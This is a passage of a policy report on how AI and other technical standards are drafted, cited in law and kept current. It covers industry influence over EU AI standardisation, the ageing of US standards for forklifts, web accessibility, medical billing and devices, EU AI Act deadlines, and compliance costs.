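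*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people who claimed in online profiles to take part in JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Universities and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society groups for 9%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current representatives, while most European companies had only one.

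Large firms have an advantage beyond their numbers, because experts join through national standards bodies and a multinational can join in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told the campaigners that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point.

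The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it accepted, in written answers to the campaigners, that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it cited the committee's later questionnaire, which put industry in the minority. Both counts have weaknesses. The search of online profiles missed anyone who does not mention the work online, and the questionnaire covers only those who answered it. Some of the experts it counted as independents might also be consultants. The official records don't resolve the question, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

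A headcount would not fully measure influence. European trade unions complained at a January 2026 event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026) that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Votes go through the 34 national bodies, and the unions do not have an expert to send to each. The EU does help, paying the trade union confederation about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, not only AI, and the main consumer group about €1.37 million. An organisation for small businesses also leads the working group that handles the AI standards on risk management and quality management.

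Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 about the lack of transparency in the development of EU AI standards, and she opened an inquiry that September. Her office's notice, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, distinguishes these standards from ordinary technical ones because their drafters also have to make discretionary choices about how high-risk AI should protect fundamental rights.

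The Commission argued that it may check the standards bodies' work against the law but may not interfere in the technical content. It also rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good argument against banning experts with conflicts but a weak one against disclosure, since an expert could name an employer and still take part. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model.

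The law on access to drafting papers remains unsettled because the Court of Justice, when it ruled on finished standards, took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho noted this gap in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them and is working to bring in more civil society groups. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced a request that the Commission use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open. Because she found no maladministration, the request is a set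 of suggestions that the Commission is free to decline.

Hennessy argues in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has many ways to steer standards bodies but could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation by using them. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be a milder step and would let outsiders see whether agreement among seven delegations came from seven organisations or from one.

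### Is one strong standard better than three weak ones?

Supporters of a shared standard can reply that it would attract more money and expertise than three separate ones. In the worked example, it would have to cut the share of hazards missed from 10% to 3%. Pooling could cut it much further. If each sector's experts independently searched the same draft for omissions, all three would miss a given hazard only once in 1,000 times, and the expected loss would fall to 0.01.

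A larger committee can catch more hazards if its members work independently, but its size does not guarantee that they will. Thirty experts who all start from one company's draft may miss the same hazards that ten would have missed. A shared standard would benefit most if each sector's group wrote its own list of hazards before the groups negotiated a text.

The Commission's review provides another check. If the drafters miss 10% of hazards, the reviewers would have to catch about seven in ten of those omissions to bring the rate down to 3%. Their checklist covers whether the requirements are clear, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the text agrees with the legislation and the Commission's request. A standard could pass all of these checks and still omit a hazard that the legislation describes only in general terms.

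Cryptography provides the best support for sharing one standard. Experts everywhere attack the same few algorithms, and the labs' joint statement states that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A bank that invented its own cipher would almost certainly be less safe. But a successful attack on an algorithm is usually easy to recognise, whereas an AI standard can omit a hazard for years without any comparable sign of failure.

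The alternative to one standard may also be no standard at all. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that where published specifications are missing, the provider's own documents tend to become the measure of compliance. It cites the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No external standard defined an acceptable error rate, so nothing forced an early correction. The article also warns that standards bodies are often short of money and that industry participants have a reason to keep specifications loose. A shared standard improves on this situation only if its requirements are specific enough for a regulator to find that a firm has failed them.

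### Can firms prove compliance another way?

A firm can work around a standard's flaws unless the law makes the standard binding. A European provider, for instance, could reject EN 18286 and design its own quality system with a clause on changes made by suppliers. Its records would also help others, because they would give regulators evidence in a different form.

Perhaps few vendors will depart from the standard, because defending a different method takes extra work. If nine in ten follow it, an omission in the standard affects all nine. It can also affect the tenth, because an assessor is likely to judge that vendor's method against the standard and may not ask about a hazard the standard omits.

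Freedom to use independent judgement can achieve little, as the example of money market funds shows. The SEC's rule never allowed the funds to rely on credit ratings alone, and they also had to decide for themselves that each investment carried minimal credit risk. The Reserve Primary Fund nevertheless held $785 million of debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which still had investment-grade ratings on the morning it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. The fund's shares fell below their usual price of $1 the next day, and investors rushed to withdraw money from other funds too.

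### Can regulators withdraw a flawed standard?

The main European remedy for a flawed standard is a formal objection, which only the European Parliament or a member state can lodge. Under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation, the objector must explain in detail how the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission consults experts before deciding whether to restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. A hospital, a patient or a national banking supervisor would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

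A restriction can apply to only part of a standard. In 2015, after a formal objection, the Commission published the reference to a standard for earth-moving machinery, whose basic text dated from 2006, but excluded its section on the operator's field of view. Manufacturers that followed the rest of the standard kept their presumption of conformity, except for the legal requirements on visibility, which protect people working near the machines.

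If Standard G were a harmonised standard, the Commission could do the same, leaving the reference in place but stating that the standard gives no presumption of conformity for the control of changes by suppliers. Vendors would keep most of the benefit but have to deal with the omission themselves.

This remedy depends on somebody noticing the flaw, which is the hardest step when all the evidence has the same form. Full withdrawal would also mean that providers in every sector lost their presumption on the same day, and assessors would face a rush of firms trying to prove compliance by other means. The more widely firms use a standard, the more disruptive it is to withdraw, so the Commission might hesitate longest over the flaws that affect the most firms.

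A replacement for a flawed standard might not be ready. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to write any. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient, and in the meantime it might fill gaps with guidance.

In the United States, the remedy for a flawed standard depends on the type of reference. The FDA can withdraw its recognition of a device standard by publishing a notice, but an agency that has incorporated a standard normally has to amend its rules. In Nevada, a flaw in PCI DSS stays in the legal requirement until the card industry's council corrects the standard or the state legislature changes the law.

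## Why do standards stay in law after they are out of date?

Standards can stay in law for years after regulators have publicly called them outdated. This is ossification, in which a rule stays fixed after the technology or knowledge behind it has changed. It has at least four possible causes, and American experience with forklifts, websites, medical bills and medical devices shows how much each one matters.

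### Four ways a rule gets stuck

The simplest cause is that amending the law is slow. An American agency that wants to cite a newer edition usually has to propose the change, invite comments, answer them and publish a final rule, which opponents can then challenge in court. The standards body can publish a new edition without these steps, so the law falls behind unless the agency keeps assigning staff to update it.

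Sunk costs also keep outdated standards in law. A hospital that has bought software and trained staff for the 2026 edition of Standard G would have to pay again to meet the 2028 edition. It may ask the regulator to leave the rule unchanged, even if it would have accepted the newer edition had that come first.

A safe harbour can discourage firms from exceeding a standard even when they are free to do so. Suppose an improved fraud screen would cost a payment firm £200,000 a year and cut its fines for wrongly blocked payments from £300,000 to £50,000. Without a safe harbour, the firm gains £50,000 a year by buying the screen. If a safe harbour already protects it from those fines, the screen only adds £200,000 a year to its costs.

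Finally, agencies that cite the same document may each wait for another to update first. If the health regulator alone moves to the 2028 edition, the vendor has to satisfy two editions and will complain to the health regulator.

### Forklifts and the 1969 edition

On 29 May 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required forklifts and similar trucks to meet the design standard ANSI B56.1-1969. It could act quickly because Congress had told it to adopt existing consensus standards during its first two years, but Congress gave it no such shortcut for replacing them. According to OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks Design Standard Update* (2022), the standard's publishers revised it twelve times between 1975 and 2020. The rule still cites the 1969 edition.

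OSHA proposed in February 2022 to cite the newest editions for new trucks. In 2026 it moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions, meaning it expects to take no action for at least 12 months, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda*. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reports that a general project to improve OSHA's standards moved to the same list.

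Amendment is slow here because it is a low-priority job that keeps getting postponed. Sunk costs explain little of the delay, because manufacturers typically build to recent editions, according to OSHA. A truck made in 1990, for example, would normally follow the 1988 edition.

The lag has probably done little harm for the same reason. OSHA's preliminary view was that trucks built to any of the later editions protect workers at least as well as the 1969 design. The main problem was that an employer with a better truck could still be in breach of the old text. OSHA therefore proposed to accept any existing truck that the employer can show is equally protective. Other old references have also lost their practical importance. OSHA (2005) deleted five outdated ones from its rules on tools, welding and sawmills and said that workers would lose no protection.

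### Web accessibility

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are testable criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. One requires text to stay readable when magnified. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops the web's technical standards, published version 2.0 in December 2008, 2.1 in June 2018 and 2.2 in October 2023.

US federal agencies must follow accessibility standards written by the Access Board, a small federal agency, under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act. The Board issued its first set in December 2000 and in 2006 formed a committee to revise it. The Access Board's *Preamble to the Final Rule* (2017) lists a committee report in 2008, draft rules in 2010 and 2011, a formal proposal in 2015 and a final rule in January 2017. That rule adopted WCAG 2.0, which was then eight years old. Agencies had to comply from 18 January 2018, and version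 2.1 came out less than five months later.

The Board used some of that time to improve the rule. The 2010 draft paraphrased WCAG, and commenters objected that the rewording made it ambiguous, so the 2011 draft cited WCAG directly. The Board also issued the 2011 draft partly to align with European standards bodies, whose 2014 standard closely followed that draft. Waiting for others delayed the rule but helped manufacturers that sell in both markets.

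The delay also caused problems because the 2000 standards grouped their requirements by product, such as websites, telephones and desktop computers, and smartphones did not fit any one group. By 2015, commenters agreed most strongly on the need to finish the update.

The update was easy to attack on economic grounds because, in the Board's central estimate, it would cost about $182 million a year and bring measurable benefits of $72 million. The Board argued that much of the value, such as equality and dignity, could not be given a dollar value. It also let websites and software that met the 2000 standards stay as they were until someone altered them, which protected past spending.

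A separate rule from the US Department of Justice covers state and local governments. The department began work on it in 2010, withdrew its drafts in 2017, started again in 2023 and finished in April 2024. The rule uses the June 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, even though version 2.2 was already six months old (Department of Justice, 2024).

One reason the agency cited an earlier version was that version 2.2 was finalized two days after the public comment period closed. An agency that wants the public to comment on a finished text must choose one that exists when it proposes the rule, so the cited text is already getting older before the rule takes effect.

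The department also kept a criterion on the tidiness of a page's code, which the World Wide Web Consortium now calls "obsolete", because it thought removing one criterion would confuse people. It reduced the effect by letting governments follow version 2.2 instead and by excusing failures that make no difference to users.

The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms and small governments, wanted an even older edition, version 2.0. It argued that towns should not face a stricter standard than the federal government, which had to meet only that version. This is the clearest evidence that one agency's old citation can discourage another from citing a newer edition, although the Department of Justice rejected the argument and adopted a newer edition on its own.

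In April 2026, four days before larger governments had to comply with its disability nondiscrimination rule, the Department of Justice postponed their deadline to April 2027 and the deadline for smaller governments to April 2028. By the later date, the edition of the standard cited in the rule will be almost ten years old. In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the department accepted complaints from schools, colleges and small governments that they lacked the money and staff. It also gave the standard's age as a reason for the delay, mentioning the confusing banner on the cited web page that reads "This version is outdated!"

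Most of these objectors wanted to avoid future spending. Accessibility groups, however, argued that a delay would penalise colleges that had already invested. Sunk costs can therefore help keep a new rule in place as well as an old one, depending on who has already paid.

Agencies that share a standard do not always change their deadlines together. When the Department of Justice extended its digital accessibility deadlines, a similar rule from the federal health department still required compliance by May 2026 or May 2027, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

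Almost nothing in the 2008 text is wrong. Version 2.0 had 38 criteria at the two levels that the law requires, and version 2.2 keeps 37 of them. But version 2.2 has 55 such criteria, so a law that cites version 2.0 omits 18 of them. Many of the additions help people who use phones, have low vision or have cognitive disabilities, so the old version gives these groups less protection.

### Medical billing

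HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also sets the electronic formats that hospitals and insurers use for claims and payments. A standards body called X12 writes most of them. Its members voted on version 5010 in 2003 (Banks, 2023, *NCVHS Update*). The government adopted that version in 2009 and required it from 1 January 2012. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, still lists it in *Adopted Standards and Operating Rules* as the standard for everything except retail pharmacy.

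In June 2022 X12 asked to move claims and payment notices to a newer version, 8020, and leave the other formats on 5010. The health department's advisory committee on health data, NCVHS (2023), acknowledged "the obsolescence of version 005010" but advised against the change. It feared the two versions would not work together, and objected that 8020 could not carry the next international set of disease codes and that nobody had supplied adequate figures on costs and benefits.

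Some firms told the committee that they could not provide such figures until the government had proposed a rule, but the committee wanted better figures before it would recommend one.

Waiting for others has its strongest effect on electronic health claims, where mainly firms do the waiting. A forklift maker can adopt a new edition alone, but a hospital can't send a claim in a new format until the insurer can read it. A hospital that wants the newer format therefore gains nothing by buying it early, which makes the lag harder to work around. One large health system, which exchanged more than 80 million electronic transactions in 2022, testified that running different versions side by side would need extra software development.

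The federal health department (HHS, 2024) updated the formats for retail pharmacy claims in a rule that took effect on 11 February 2025. Those formats come from a different standards body, and HHS could update them without changing the ones hospitals use.

In December 2025 X12 (2025) asked again, this time to move all its required formats to version 8060 together, which addresses the committee's objection to a partial update. WEDI (2026), an industry group for electronic health data, ran a survey and a public hearing for CMS on the request. A later WEDI presentation shows that CMS also asked the industry whether version 8060 resolves the committee's concerns. The government would still have to propose a rule, consider comments and allow time for the change. Version 5010 took nine years to go from X12's vote to compulsory use, so at a similar pace version 8060 would become compulsory in about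 2034.

### Medical devices

Rules that a regulator writes itself can also go out of date. The FDA kept its 1996 quality rules for device makers while ISO 13485 went through new editions in 2003 and 2016. It did not decide to switch to the 2016 edition until February 2024, with effect two years later, when its own rules were about 30 years old and the ISO edition was ten.

Industry resistance explains little of this delay, because the FDA expected the rule to save most device makers money. The slow process of amending regulations is a better explanation. The ten-year-old edition did little harm because no newer one had replaced it when the rule took effect.

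| Rule | Text in the rule | Newer edition | Lag | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA forklift rule | ANSI B56.1-1969 | 1975, then 11 more | 51 years so far | Slow amendment |
| Section 508 rules of 2000 | Access Board's own text | WCAG 2.0, 2008 | 8 years, until 2017 | Slow amendment, some waiting for others |
| Section 508 rules of 2017 | WCAG 2.0 | WCAG 2.1, 2018 | At least 6 years | Slow amendment |
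| State and local web rule | WCAG 2.1, 2018 | WCAG 2.2, 2023 | 3 years so far | Slow amendment, cost of complying |
| HIPAA billing formats | X12 version 5010 | Version 8020, proposed in 2022 | At least 4 years so far | Waiting for others, slow amendment |
| FDA device quality rules | FDA's own text of 1996 | ISO 13485:2016 | 10 years, until 2026 | Slow amendment |

These cases give little support to the idea that safe harbours stop firms from improving. The Section 508 exemption for old websites comes closest, since it removed the legal reason to upgrade them, but its effect on agencies is hard to separate from ordinary neglect. Safe harbours do, in principle, weaken the incentive to improve, but how strongly firms respond probably depends on their other reasons to do so. A forklift maker has customers who care about injuries, whereas a shopper who is wrongly blocked may never learn which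 firm's screen was responsible.

### How many references are out of date?

There seems to be no reliable count of the outdated standards that remain in law. The Department of Labor says that OSHA's updating projects cover "nearly 200 consensus and industry standards", but it doesn't explain how it counted them or how many it has finished updating.

A researcher could compare the editions that federal rules cite with the editions that publishers now sell, starting from NIST's database of incorporated standards. However, for the 2024 web rule, the database lists the September 2023 revision of WCAG 2.1, whereas the rule adopts the June 2018 text. A count based on the database would therefore understate the age of that citation by about five years. It would also treat all old editions alike, though the forklift and web cases show that age is a poor measure of harm.

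### What agencies can do about lag

The main official advice on updating is in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The Conference found that some agencies had already reduced the burden of updating. Some joined the committees that write the standards, so that they knew what changes were coming. Others announced that they would not penalise firms for following a newer edition that the agencies considered at least as good.

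The Conference endorsed both practices and asked agencies to publish the principles they use when they excuse firms in this way. For uncontroversial updates, it recommended direct final rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a final rule without proposing it first and withdraws it if anyone objects. It also warned agencies not to avoid the problem by moving references into non-binding guidance, because requirements they mean to enforce belong in rules.

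Its most ambitious proposal was for Congress to let anyone petition an agency to adopt a revised standard, explaining what had changed and what the update would cost. The agency would publish the petition and take comments. It could then issue a final rule without the usual procedure if the update was beneficial and fitted the rule's purpose. Firms that want the new edition would do much of the preparation.

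These measures address slow amendment and would help most in cases like the forklift rule, where few people object. They would help less with medical billing, because the firms that would have to change formats together disagree about the cost. Excusing firms that follow a newer edition helps those that want to improve but does not require the others to adopt it. OSHA's 2022 forklift proposal combined an updated citation with an exemption for better trucks, and it still stalled.

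### Which AI requirements would age fastest?

Tests with fixed questions are the most likely to fail, because an AI model can learn the answers. A 1969 load test for a forklift's overhead guard doesn't get easier over time, but once an AI test is public, its questions can end up in the data developers use to train new models.

Suppose the 2026 edition of a standard requires a model to answer 85% of 1,000 published questions correctly, and a vendor's model can answer 80% without having seen them. Each year another tenth of the questions leaks into its training data, and the model gets all the leaked ones right. Its score rises to 82% after one year, 84% after two and 86% after three, so it passes in the third year without having improved at the task. If the law cites the 2026 edition specifically, the regulator must accept that result until it amends the rule.

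A standard can reduce this problem by specifying how assessors should write new questions, so the questions can change while its text stays the same. Assessors would then have to keep the questions secret and make each set equally difficult, which costs more than running a published test.

Lists of product types also go out of date. The Access Board's product categories stopped working when one device could be a telephone, a camera and a computer, so its 2017 rule replaced them with requirements based on what the technology does. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI from American bank guidance may go out of date in the same way, because a loan model that adds a language model to a conventional score is hard to classify as covered or excluded.

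Delay in updating a standard does more harm when the technology it covers spreads quickly. In a 2026 notice, the Department of Justice pointed out that local governments are using generative AI to produce a large amount of public content, some of which screen readers cannot interpret. More of that content accumulates with each year of delay. An old forklift rule, by comparison, applies to a fleet that employers replace gradually.

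Lag is less serious for most AI standards because they would not require a hospital and a bank to use identical systems. A vendor can therefore usually follow a newer edition without waiting for its customers, as forklift makers did. The billing problem would return only for parts that have to work together, such as formats for reporting incidents or for recording what an AI agent may buy. An industry can update such a shared requirement on a fixed schedule when one body controls the dates, as the card industry does for PCI DSS through contracts.

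Process rules age more slowly than tests because they require a firm to find the current answer rather than prescribing one. Standard G's clause on identifying risks covers the risks known in 2026 and will cover those known in 2036 without rewording. The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 stayed current for ten years this way, and the old American guidance on bank models lasted 15 because it called for independent criticism of any type of model.

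This durability comes partly from demanding less. A clause that sets no error limit can't contain an outdated one, and ISO 13485 is still current partly because it does not mention training data. The people who check compliance then have to keep up with new hazards themselves. Bank examiners could ask about hazards that the 2011 guidance did not cover, because they had broad powers to question the bank. A court considering a payment firm's safe harbour asks only whether the firm followed the text, so a process rule written in 2026 protects the firm in 2036 even if its risk review misses hazards that better-informed firms test for.

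## What does it cost to update the rules when AI models change quickly?

Fast-moving AI creates two separate costs. When a standards body publishes a new edition, regulators have to decide whether to adopt it and firms have to learn it. When a vendor changes its model, somebody may have to check again that the product meets the rules, even though the rules have not changed. If the standards body revises its text every two years and the vendor retrains its model every month, the first cost arises once in two years and the second could arise 24 times.

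### How long the EU's first AI standard took

The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The standards bodies missed the original deadline and a later one, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

| Date | Event | Months after the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards | 0 |
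| April 2025 | First deadline passes | 23 |
| August 2025 | Second deadline passes | 27 |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry on EN 18286 opens | 29 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect | 41 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for credit scoring | 54 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices | 62 |

The adoption date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the enquiry date from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The median European standard takes 28.5 months from request to completion, according to a CEN document cited in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025). EN 18286 took about nine months longer, even though the standards bodies had agreed in October 2025 to let drafts go straight to publication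 after a successful enquiry.

Part of the explanation is technical. Bisconti and Galisai note that mature, shared methods for assessing AI are still emerging, so the drafters had less settled practice to write down than a committee writing a forklift standard would have. They also could not simply copy international standards, because those define risk differently from the AI Act. Kilian and colleagues add that committee members struggled to agree on new work and had to reconcile the needs of different industries.

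The official deadlines were also unrealistic. In early 2025, weeks before the April deadline, the committee's work programme forecast a vote on the quality management standard for 29 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced its approval in June, ahead of that forecast. The same programme forecast votes on standards for bias and data quality in June 2026, cybersecurity in July and risk management in September, but all of these were still in development in late October.

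European Union lawmakers responded by giving credit-scoring vendors 16 more months to comply and makers of regulated products 12 more. In recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, they blamed late standards, but also late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised firms' costs significantly, but they gave no figure and did not estimate what loan applicants lose by waiting 16 more months for the Act's protection.

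### Why the new deadlines are fixed

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a flexible start date for the high-risk duties, tied to when the standards and other support were in place (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Once the Commission issued a decision confirming that the support was ready, the duties would apply six months later to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 12 months later to AI in regulated products. If no decision came, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

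The Council and the Parliament both rejected this mechanism, according to Cuatrecasas, and turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the two institutions agreed on fixed dates before they began negotiating. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

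In recital 40, lawmakers gave legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays as their reasons. Under the Commission's plan, a credit-scoring vendor would not have known its deadline until the Commission announced it, and would then have had only six months. Most of the firms Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought they needed about 12 months to comply with a single standard, even with outside help. A flexible date would also have given companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly, since each month's delay would have postponed their own duties until the latest dates arrived.

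The Commission's plan had one real advantage, because firms would not have faced duties before they had standards to follow. Under the original fixed date, the high-risk duties would have started before the standards were ready. Lawmakers delayed the duties only at the last moment, with the Omnibus taking effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. A fixed date gives firms certainty only if they believe that lawmakers will keep to it.

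The same problem could arise with the new dates. EN 18286 gained legal effect more than 13 months before the credit-scoring duties begin, which is just enough time by the interviewed firms' estimate. If another standard came out at the end of January 2027 and the Commission again took three months to cite it, vendors would have seven months before the duties begin. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale, only three months before those vendors need it.

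### How much models changed in the meantime

In March 2026, after EN 18286's public enquiry but before its approval, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all the environments, but the best models scored below 1%. In November, about a month after EN 18286 gained legal effect, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

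The comparison does not show that EN 18286 is already out of date, because the standard sets no pass mark and puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a triage aid is safe. The pace of model improvement matters more for the unfinished standards on accuracy and robustness. If a committee had chosen a test in March because no model could pass it, the test might have become too easy before the committee finished voting.

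### Three regulators and one standard

Each new edition of a standard restarts the adoption process. Suppose all three regulators in the vendor's sectors use dated references to Standard G, and the standards body publishes a new edition every 24 months. The payments regulator takes 9 months to adopt each edition, the banking regulator 18 and the health regulator 30. The table covers the 24 months after the fourth edition comes out.

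| Months since the fourth edition | Payments rule cites | Banking rule cites | Health rule cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Third | Third | Second |
| 6 to 9 | Third | Third | Third |
| 9 to 18 | Fourth | Third | Third |
| 18 to 24 | Fourth | Fourth | Third |

All three rules cite the same edition for only 3 months in every 24, and by then that edition is out of date. For the other 21 months, the vendor has to satisfy two editions with one model. In the earlier example, that means 110 checks instead of 100 if ten requirements differ between editions. The health rule never cites the current edition, because the next one always appears six months before the regulator finishes updating the rule.

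The calculation works for any set of delays:

months on a shared edition = months between editions − (slowest delay − fastest delay)

Here this is 24 − (30 − 9) = 3. A negative result means that the regulators never all cite the same edition.

Under this formula, if a standards body published every 12 months to keep up with AI, the shared period for the same three regulators would fall from 3 months to none. Publishing every 36 months would raise it to 15 months, but the text would be older. The vendor would do better if the slowest regulator moved faster. If the health regulator took 18 months instead of 30, the three rules would share an edition for 15 months in every 24.

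The regulators could also agree to switch editions on the same day. If all three waited 30 months, the vendor would never have to follow two editions at once, but all its customers would rely on a text at least one edition out of date. Coordination therefore cuts the vendor's costs, but protecting patients and borrowers also requires quick updates.

Real delays can be much longer than 30 months, as the FDA's eight years with ISO 13485 show. The EU has an advantage here, because a single Commission decision changes the edition for every sector under the AI Act. A vendor of medical and credit AI would move to a new edition of EN 18286 once. It would still have to follow ISO 13485 on a separate timetable for its medical product. (Lawmakers can also make a reference undated, so that no regulator has to act, but this has difficulties of its own.)

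### When a changed model counts as a new one in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems that were already on the market when the duties began. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. After a "significant change", the vendor must meet all the high-risk duties, including the conformity assessment.

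The Omnibus sets no numerical test for a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements or alters its intended purpose.

If the vendor sells its credit model to a first bank in November 2027, a month before the deadline, it can sell the same model to a second bank in 2029 and still have no high-risk duties. Moving the software to faster servers should not change that. Selling the model to landlords to score tenants would trigger the duties, because the purpose is new. Replacing the component the vendor rents from a larger AI company with a newer generation probably would too, since recital 128 gives a change of software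 architecture as an example of what can require a new assessment.

Monthly retraining is harder to classify. The design stays the same, but the model's accuracy and its treatment of different groups can shift. A vendor that has been through a conformity assessment can plan for this, because Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and recorded in its technical documentation. The older credit model was never assessed, so its vendor had no occasion to specify changes in advance. On a literal reading, any retraining that affects compliance could end the older model's exemption. The vendor would have to judge for itself whether compliance was affected, and a regulator might disagree years later.

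The exemption also gives vendors a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid improving them. If a better design would bring in €150,000 but require full compliance costing €200,000, the vendor will keep the old design, and its errors will continue to affect the bank's customers. A safe harbour has a similar effect on investment, but here the vendor gains protection without following any standard.

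That incentive may be weaker for AI than for machinery, because AI companies regularly retire older models, and a vendor that rents one must then switch to another. Rapid progress could therefore bring many exempt systems under the Act sooner than their vendors expect.

The same update can cost the vendor very different amounts in its three markets. If the triage aid is a medical device that needs a certificate, a notified body may have to review the change. The vendor can reassess a credit model itself, and a fraud screen needs no reassessment under the high-risk rules.

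### Approving future changes in advance

American device law faced this problem earlier. A manufacturer normally has to file a new application with the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That works for a hip implant that changes every few years, but a manufacturer of software that learns from new data would have to either file applications constantly or stop improving the model.

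Congress offered an alternative in December 2022, when it allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts.

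The first part lists the planned modifications. The vendor might say that it will retrain the triage aid every three months on new patient records, without changing its design or purpose.

The second part is a protocol for how the vendor will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release each modification. For the triage aid, the protocol might require at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on patients the model has never seen, and at least 87% sensitivity in every age group. If a retrained version reached only 88% sensitivity overall, the vendor could not release it.

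The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they might interact with one another.

A plan can save the vendor a lot of money and time. The most common device application, the 510(k), carried a standard fee of $26,067 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and the FDA aims to decide on each one within 90 days of review time. Without a plan, four updates a year would cost the vendor more than $104,000 in fees alone. Each review would take about as long as the gap between updates, so hospitals would always run a version that the vendor had already replaced. With a plan, the vendor goes through one review at the start, although that review is more demanding.

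The protocol might require the vendor to show only that each update is no more than one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it. Sensitivity could then fall from 90% to 82% over eight quarterly updates without a failed test. A fixed minimum sensitivity would prevent this, as would comparing every update with the version that the FDA reviewed.

Change control plans are much less useful for big advances in AI. The device has to keep its intended use, and the FDA advises manufacturers to propose a limited number of specific changes that they can test. A vendor can describe next quarter's retraining quite precisely, but not a language model that nobody has built yet. Replacing the triage aid's whole design with such a model would normally require a new application. The plans therefore reduce the cost of frequent small changes but barely affect the cost of rare large ones.

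The EU's exemption for planned changes uses the same idea. But the vendor of a credit model assesses its own plan, so nobody outside the firm has to agree that the plan's limits are strict enough.

### What firms expect to pay

In 2021 the Commission estimated that a provider would pay about €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the technical requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The researchers multiplied the hours they expected each task to take by an average wage. They did this three years before the Act became law, when no standard existed.

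Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, with between 5 and about 4,000 staff, in sectors including health care, finance and manufacturing.

| Estimate | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements, per high-risk system | Commission, 2021 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verification, per high-risk system | Commission, 2021 | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| New quality management system | Study for the Commission, 2021 | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year |
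| Dedicated compliance staff | AI providers interviewed by Kilian and colleagues | About €100,000 a year, plus 10% to 20% of managers' time |
| Certification | One medical technology company in the same interviews | More than €200,000 |
| Compliance overall | Legal technology companies in the same interviews | €200,000 to €300,000 a year |

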